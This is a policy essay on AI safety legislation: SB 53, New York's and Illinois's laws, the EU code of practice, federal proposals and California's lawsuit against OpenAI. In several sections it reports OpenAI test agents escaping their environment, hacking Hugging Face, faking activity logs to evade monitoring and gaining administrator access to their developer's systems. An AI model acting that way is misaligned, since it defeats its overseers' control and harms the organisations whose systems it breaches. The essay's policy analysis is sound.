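The case for this design is that companies know most about their models, so the state should let them choose their methods and then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but the state has few means of checking companies' claims. SB 53 requires no audits, and companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the San Francisco Public Press points out that officials have no authority to review the redactions.

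In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of incident reports by January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders will learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies had them.

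### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 53 is the second attempt at an AI safety law by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have regulated safety directly, by requiring developers to take precautions before training a large model and barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 was weaker from the start and was weakened further in its final weeks.

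| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Disclosure only | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

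SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat if the computing power for a model cost $100 million. The present maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta.

The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to SB 1047. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message, writing that the bill singled out models for their size rather than for how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned the expert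 report on which Wiener based SB 53.

It is harder to establish who asked for each of the later cuts. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen and says they were made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't name who proposed them. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, his office said it was unable to answer.

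According to Gizmodo, which cites Politico, the technology industry was partly responsible for the switch from granular disclosures to high-level ones. OpenAI also sent Newsom a letter asking him to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal standards if they are at least as strict, though the letter may not have been the reason.

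The committee's analysis is stronger evidence of industry influence than most of the older cases offer, because it is an official document that gives the opponents' concerns as the reason for the cuts. But it doesn't show that the industry captured the law. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 supported it to the end, presumably because they preferred a weak law to another veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying that it largely matched the company's existing practice. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. The law probably costs these companies little, which a sceptic would say explains their praise.

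People have also moved between the institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined the office that receives the companies' reports. There is no evidence that either shaped the law for a future employer, but the field is small, and few of its experts have no ties to the companies or the regulators.

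### Below the reporting threshold

Because of the cuts, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems in July 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident apply only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied to the OpenAI agents because they had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state evidently disagreed.

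Some of the gaps in coverage come from the amendments of September 2025, which narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. For example, a company would previously have had to report a theft of model weights that created a safety risk, but now it has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, when a report is of little use as a warning.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He wrote the bill, so he is not neutral, but he is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Any claim that the bill's audits would have prevented the attack is much more speculative. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported both bills, argues that California could have started setting up mandatory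 audits, and that companies would have had to take extra measures to prevent such losses of control.

OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that no other major developer had called for changes to the law. The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it in 2026.

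OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was also narrow. It covered conduct that could both get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The July attack fits this definition well. But California has since alleged that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. That would not meet the definition, although a model that can take over its developer's computers is at least as worrying as one that can read another organisation's files.

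### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much tougher than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that version also banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

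The Illinois legislature passed its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June, when the Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other texts. By November, Ziosi listed Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 had inspired a similar framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
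| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. As first passed, the New York bill covered events that merely increased the risk of critical harm. The Forum's comparison, however, describes all three state texts as generally requiring actual harm, so New York would probably have learned about the July attack from the news, as California did.

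The most important difference is that Illinois requires audits, a requirement California deleted. An auditor with access to a company's records can find out whether it follows its framework, which neither California nor New York officials can easily do. Since a company is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, an Illinois audit would in practice also cover much of what California regulates.

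### The European code of practice

The EU ended up with similar rules, but its binding duties came first. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

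These duties are too broad for a company to know exactly what it has to do. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. One that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and the Commission warned that it might send such companies more requests for information. Britain's law on connected devices uses the ETSI standard in much the same way.

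Like SB 53, the code requires a safety framework, but it gives the company less freedom over its contents. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI chose to drop persuasion from its framework and Google chose to add manipulation, but both have signed the code and now have to assess harmful manipulation in Europe. The code also sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. The July attack would have come closer to requiring a report under that rule than under SB 53, though it is debatable how far the Act applies to experimental models that are not yet on the European market.

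More than two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The big Chinese developers were also missing from the initial list.

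Meta welcomed California's SB 53 two months after rejecting the European code. SB 53 lets Meta write its own framework, while the code would have specified much of what to include. The code also has a copyright chapter, which SB 53 lacks and which may have mattered to Meta as much as the safety rules did.

Since 2 August 2026, a year after these rules took effect, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to tell how willing the Commission will be to use these powers, especially against American companies.

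### Federal and British proposals

Congress has spent as much effort on stopping state AI laws as on writing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined safety rules with a narrower form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

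The draft copied much of SB 53, including the published framework and the 15-day deadline, but its definition of a critical incident didn't require actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it would also have created licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. Large developers would have had to hire one within a year and again every six months. The auditors would have seen unredacted documents and judged both whether a company followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

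In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. They could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, and rules on how companies offer or use AI once it is on the market. The trade looks reasonable if the federal rules work, but states would have been unable to enforce their own development rules even if the federal agency did little.

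The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which followed in July 2026, kept the idea of licensed auditors and also addressed preemption, but it has not become law. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, one senator's objection stopped a separate bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. A single objection can stop a bill only when supporters ask the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, so the objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for this one. Chemical site security had lapsed after a similar objection three years earlier.

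Britain's Labour Party proposed binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea in softer language. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. Parliament has not passed such a law, so the agreements are still voluntary.

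### California's suit against OpenAI

Legislators in Washington and London have not yet acted, but a court may impose duties on OpenAI before they do. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company over the July attack.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, but not SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind. The second concerns public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that endanger or obstruct the community at large. California has used this doctrine against lead paint makers, who settled in 2019 for $305 million.

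Bonta could in principle cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the older laws suit his allegations better. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", whereas SB 53 enforces only the framework that a company publishes. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, although it had removed safeguards from the models it was testing and had ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone, and the nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise.

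The number of incidents is also in dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. "Lost control" can mean anything from a trivial breach of instructions to a serious attack, so the gap of more than 50 may be less alarming than it sounds. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details that would show how serious the incidents were, and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

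OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies did disclose similar incidents, but their disclosures are a weak defence to a claim about what OpenAI told the public.

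The independent reports also have limits that a court would not have to accept. Mission Local found that the outside investigators had agreed to examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They had also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company responded. The lawsuit centres on those questions, and a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents about them.

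If Bonta wins, OpenAI would have to pay penalties, give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests its models. The changes to testing could matter most, because a court order would make particular safeguards legally binding, and OpenAI could be held in contempt of court if it ignored them. The judge would need some standard for adequate safeguards, and the companies' own frameworks and codes are an obvious source. But common practice may be a poor guide, since METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

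Four days before Bonta, a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The coalition is asking for far more than Bonta is, and is much less likely to succeed.

### One promise under three laws

The same promise can have quite different legal effects under SB 53, the EU code and consumer protection law. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, until it had safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Suppose OpenAI rates a new model High for hacking and releases it without one of the safeguards the framework describes.

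Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards in question were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

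| | What the promise becomes | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Part of a framework that the company must follow | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Evidence of how the company meets its duty to reduce risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A public statement that must not mislead | Attorney general, local prosecutors, and customers who lost money | $2,500 per violation, in public cases only |

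Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI did not do what it had promised. The word "sufficiently" makes that difficult, because the company decides what is sufficient. It is easier to prove that a safeguard was missing than that it was weak, but only if the framework clearly required it. The watchdog could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under SB 53.

In Europe, the Commission could ask for OpenAI's report on the model, test the model, and order the company to fix it or take it off the market. Any fine would be for breaking the AI Act, since the code has no penalties. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 53, the Commission could also find the safeguards inadequate even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise.

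Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would argue that the promise misled people about the model's safety. OpenAI could answer that hardly any customers read its framework, and that a word as loose as "sufficiently" could not mislead anyone. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53, and a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

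OpenAI could also delete the promise. If it published the change and gave a reason, SB 53 would no longer require the company to keep it. OpenAI's duty in Europe to reduce the risk would stay the same, and customers who had relied on the old wording could still sue over it.

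## Whether the older record applies to advanced AI

AI companies' promises have become law unusually quickly. California's SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, whereas the British device code took six years to become law and the offshore drilling standard took 17. But even a short delay may be too long for a technology that changes this fast. AI also differs from uranium and industrial chemicals in ways that limit how much we can predict from the older cases.

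### Speed

Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. Advice on testing an AI model may therefore be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it, whereas advice on guarding plutonium stayed usable for decades because plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1972.

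AI develops quickly, so a slow route from recommendation to law is much less useful for it. That pace is also a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes and in texts that their authors can revise quickly. The dangerous goods code for ships is both binding and easy to revise, but AI would probably need a revision cycle shorter than the code's two years.

Numerical thresholds in a law can also become outdated. In October 2026 David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models, and that Sacks expected it to cover much smaller companies eventually.

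Rough arithmetic supports Sacks on this point. Suppose a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost about $3.5 million in four years.

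*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do, and that this limits how fast AI transforms society. If this is right, legislators have more time to prepare for AI in medicine or office work than the pace of technical progress suggests. Slow adoption doesn't give them more time to prevent accidents during testing, because agents can do harm before any hospital or bank adopts them, as they did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

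### Measuring dangerous capability

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated plutonium within a month. No comparable unit exists for an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of test. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks, on which progress has been rapid. When their project asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A law that relied only on checkable tasks might therefore overstate how close AI is to automating research, while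 one that relied only on open-ended tasks could miss a model that is very good at hacking, where success is easy to check.

This makes it hard to write limits on capability into law, but it is much less of an obstacle to rules about what companies do. An inspector can check whether a company isolated its test computers, reported an incident on time or gave an evaluator the records it asked for. The public also had no good data on the chemical industry's toxic releases until Congress required companies to report them. Missing measurements can be a reason to pass a reporting law early, since voluntary reporting may never produce data that outsiders can compare.

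### A handful of companies

Only six companies signed the September accord, so each can watch the others fairly closely. A company that ignores its promises is therefore more likely to be noticed than a member of a large trade association would be.

The small number of companies also makes regulatory capture more likely, because a government that needs advice on frontier models has to get much of it from the companies that build them or from people who used to work there. Agreement among a few companies also doesn't necessarily lead to law, as the DNA suppliers' screening protocol shows.

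### The price of restraint

An AI company that delays a model might expect to lose its market to a rival within months, whereas a chemical company that installed a safer valve in 1990 did not. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, according to Basu. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

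Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is plausible for practices that candidates and customers can see, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that companies did best on commitments that helped sell the product. But it gives little reason to expect a company to stop training a valuable model.

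Rivalry between states makes limits on AI even harder to accept. A country that slowed AI development could lose its lead, whereas governments that guarded their plutonium well did not fall behind in nuclear weapons as a result. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Competition therefore weakens voluntary promises more in AI than in most of the older cases. But it also gives a careful company a stronger reason to want its rivals bound by law, just as DNA suppliers that pay for screening want theirs to be.

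### How fast law followed earlier shocks

By early December 2026, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had passed no statute in response. That is within the normal range, as the time from earlier shocks to the adoption of a binding text shows:

| Shock | Binding text | Months | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks | US aviation security statute, November 2001 | 2 | Congress |
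| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 | Governments meeting at the IAEA |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | US offshore safety rule, October 2010 | 6 | A regulator with existing powers |
| September 2001 attacks | Ship and port security code, December 2002 | 15 | Governments meeting at the IMO |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | US law on disclosing toxic releases, October 1986 | 22 | Congress |
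| September 2001 attacks | US chemical site security law, October 2006 | 61 | Congress |

Unlike the July attack, all of these events killed people. Three Mile Island may be a closer comparison, since nobody died there either and the international response was voluntary guidelines. But the American nuclear regulator could act without a new statute, and it issued binding rules on emergency planning in 1980, the year after the accident. No federal agency has similar authority over frontier AI, so binding federal rules would require an act of Congress even after a very alarming accident. This difference from the older cases may matter more than the speed of the technology.

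Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

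### The case for voluntary commitments

The strongest argument for waiting to legislate is that nobody yet knows which safety tests work. A statute written now could force companies to spend years on poor tests, while a voluntary agreement lets them drop a bad method within weeks. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the White House accord, "Safety is how trust is earned." The Cato Institute's Londono sees the accord as the beginning of a standard for self-regulation.

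Sacks has put responsibility for safety on the developers and said of public fears, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The White House's proposed national policy framework calls for no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in the AI policy database AGORA. The administration may be more flexible than this suggests, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering giving the accord legal force.

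Uncertainty about tests is a good reason to let an expert body choose them, but a weaker reason to have no duties at all, since a company can report an accident without knowing which test would have predicted it. The American offshore regulator also chose to see how a voluntary standard worked, and nothing forced it to decide when it had seen enough. Overriding state laws is the hardest part of the White House position to defend. If Congress overrode them without passing federal duties, companies would no longer face penalties under SB 53 and would be left with the accord, which has none.

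### The case for binding law

Amodei's main argument for a statute is that one company's defection could endanger everyone, even if all the others behaved perfectly. His November 2026 essay, as Stanton summarises it, proposes five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers that it licensed, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined procedure.
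3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first two elements would cover models before release, which is when the July attack happened. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests making developers wait before they use a much stronger model to help develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column, gives the length of the wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the delay it wants the law to impose on everyone. This is roughly what one would expect if restraint puts a company acting alone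 at a disadvantage.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI asked for limits. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. In the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took such statements to mean that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has also called for safeguards beyond self-regulation, according to KSL's *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*. In December, Gates wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that comparing AI with the personal computer or the internet is "totally misleading", because AI can think like a human and will soon do most tasks better than people. His proposals for the first 100 days of the new Congress include compulsory safety testing, incident reports and a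 central federal body for AI, according to Marsano's *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (2026). Gates also wants Congress to track job losses and consider tax changes that favour employing people over automation.

Liability is another way to bind companies, and some people who dislike regulators support it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system in which officials approve models. A court doesn't need to choose the right safety test in advance, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find its own. The European Union's new rules on defective products, which start on 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require victims to prove that the maker was negligent.

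But liability works badly for the largest risks. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and compensation can't undo deaths. The European rules also compensate individuals but not businesses, so they would not have helped Hugging Face. Liability is better suited to frequent, moderate harms, alongside rules meant to prevent rare, very large ones.

### The charge of regulatory capture

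AIAIAI.FYI reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The argument is that Anthropic can afford auditors, resident evaluators and long risk assessments, while a new competitor may not be able to. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion about the other companies asking for rules.

Parts of the proposal serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Both measures could protect the public, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic wrote the draft bill, it would meet one test of regulatory capture, which is whether a regulated company drafted the rule.

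Other parts of the proposal would hurt Anthropic. A compulsory wait would set back the leading companies most, because it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones and would give the companies behind them time to catch up. The government could also stop Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would hardly need to propose these measures.

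Exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, would answer much of the complaint about start-ups. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, and Amodei himself argues that a single careless company is enough. A better solution might be to keep the testing requirement for every frontier model and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

Critics have made the same charge against Sacks. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Interests on both sides are a reason to examine a bill's text closely, but they don't show whether compulsory testing is a good idea.

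### Institutional reform and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues think that AI companies and many of their critics focus too much on the models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think controls on a few developers can't be the main defence. They want a broad set of protections centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected of these. They also want to reform institutions instead of defending them as they are. For example, if AI finds drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, somebody should work out how to make testing faster and safer.

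This approach is attractive because a DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order blocks an attacker whether the person got help from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. The same goes for software that is hard to hack. LaCasse reports that in November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House to speed up defensive AI tools and set security standards for autonomous agents. Gates also included defences against cyber and biological attacks among his seven steps.

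Resilience still depends on some binding rules, since voluntary DNA screening left serious gaps for years. Even with better defences elsewhere, the public would not know what is happening inside an AI company. Kapoor and colleagues present their approach as a portfolio that includes alignment, so it is compatible with much of what Amodei wants. They are sceptical, though, of relying mainly on slowing AI down.

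### Treaties and verification

A treaty could reduce the fear that a country which slows down will lose to one that doesn't, but only if each side can check on the other. Arms control offers impressive examples of such checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile the parties had declared.

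Neither treaty was foolproof. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 but later used chemical weapons again. No government has ever used the convention's procedure for demanding a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

AI is partly suited to inspection. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and to tell which, inspectors would have to examine computations that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. A finished model can also be copied onto a few disks, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

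In this respect a data centre resembles a nuclear plant, while a trained model is more like a pathogen, which is small and easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how hard it can be to control things of the second kind. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it doubted that they would catch cheats. An AI treaty would therefore be easier to verify if it limited large training runs than if it banned particular capabilities.

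Negotiators would also have to decide when the limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys existing agreements to work out which conditions should allow governments to relax restrictions on AI. The question is harder for AI than for chemical weapons because countries will want the benefits of more capable models once they can build them safely, whereas almost nobody wants to bring chemical weapons back.

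Agreeing to report accidents is much easier. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments agreed on early notification within months of Chernobyl, but the Soviet silence after the explosion suggests a hotline is weak protection when using it would embarrass the government involved.

### Designing a framework that can become good law

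The older cases suggest five features that would help a voluntary AI framework become a useful binding rule. The last column gives hypothetical clauses as examples.

| Feature | Older case | Possible clause for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | British device code | The company reports any escape from a test environment within 72 hours |
| A named public body | Offshore drilling | One agency receives the reports and can demand records |
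| Auditors the company can't dismiss | Nuclear operators' institute | The agency, not the company, appoints and removes the auditor |
| A deadline or trigger for legislation | Offshore drilling, which lacked one | Legal duties start on a set date unless every company has passed its audit |
| No displacement of stricter law | Chemical site security | States may keep stronger rules |

There is fairly good evidence that the parts of a code that become law tend to be the measurable ones, such as Britain's rule on default passwords. The risk is that legislators will choose what is easy to check over what matters. An AI law could set strict deadlines for paperwork without addressing whether a model is safe enough to train.

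Having a named agency helped in offshore drilling because the agency could act quickly after the explosion. But it had waited a long time before then, so the power to act is not enough. An agency also needs staff, as the shrinking chemical security programme at CISA shows.

The older record gives weaker support for having auditors that companies cannot remove. An American nuclear operator could hardly leave its industry's institute without alarming its regulator and its insurer, whereas Responsible Care companies hired their own certifiers, with no clear benefit. But the two industries differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of making auditors irremovable. A statute requiring AI companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would partly achieve this.

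None of the older codes had an automatic trigger for legislation, so the support for one comes mainly from what happened without it. The closest existing idea for AI is the "if-then" commitment, which a Carnegie Endowment report proposed in September 2024. As Longterm Wiki summarises it, developers and governments would promise specific safety measures that would begin when a model reached a defined capability or something went wrong. A voluntary accord can't oblige Congress to act, so an automatic trigger would have to be in a statute. Congress could pass the duties now and delay their start, which would give companies time to show that the duties were unnecessary. The expiry date should apply only to the voluntary period, because the binding rules on chemical site security had one and lapsed.

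The case for protecting stricter laws is reasonably strong, though lobbying might have stopped the tougher chemical security bill even if the industry had never written a code. The wording could follow EU ship security law, which automatically adopts new versions of the international code but lets the EU exclude a change that would clearly lower security. A federal AI law could similarly let companies strengthen their own legal duties at any time by revising their framework, but require the agency's consent to weaken them.
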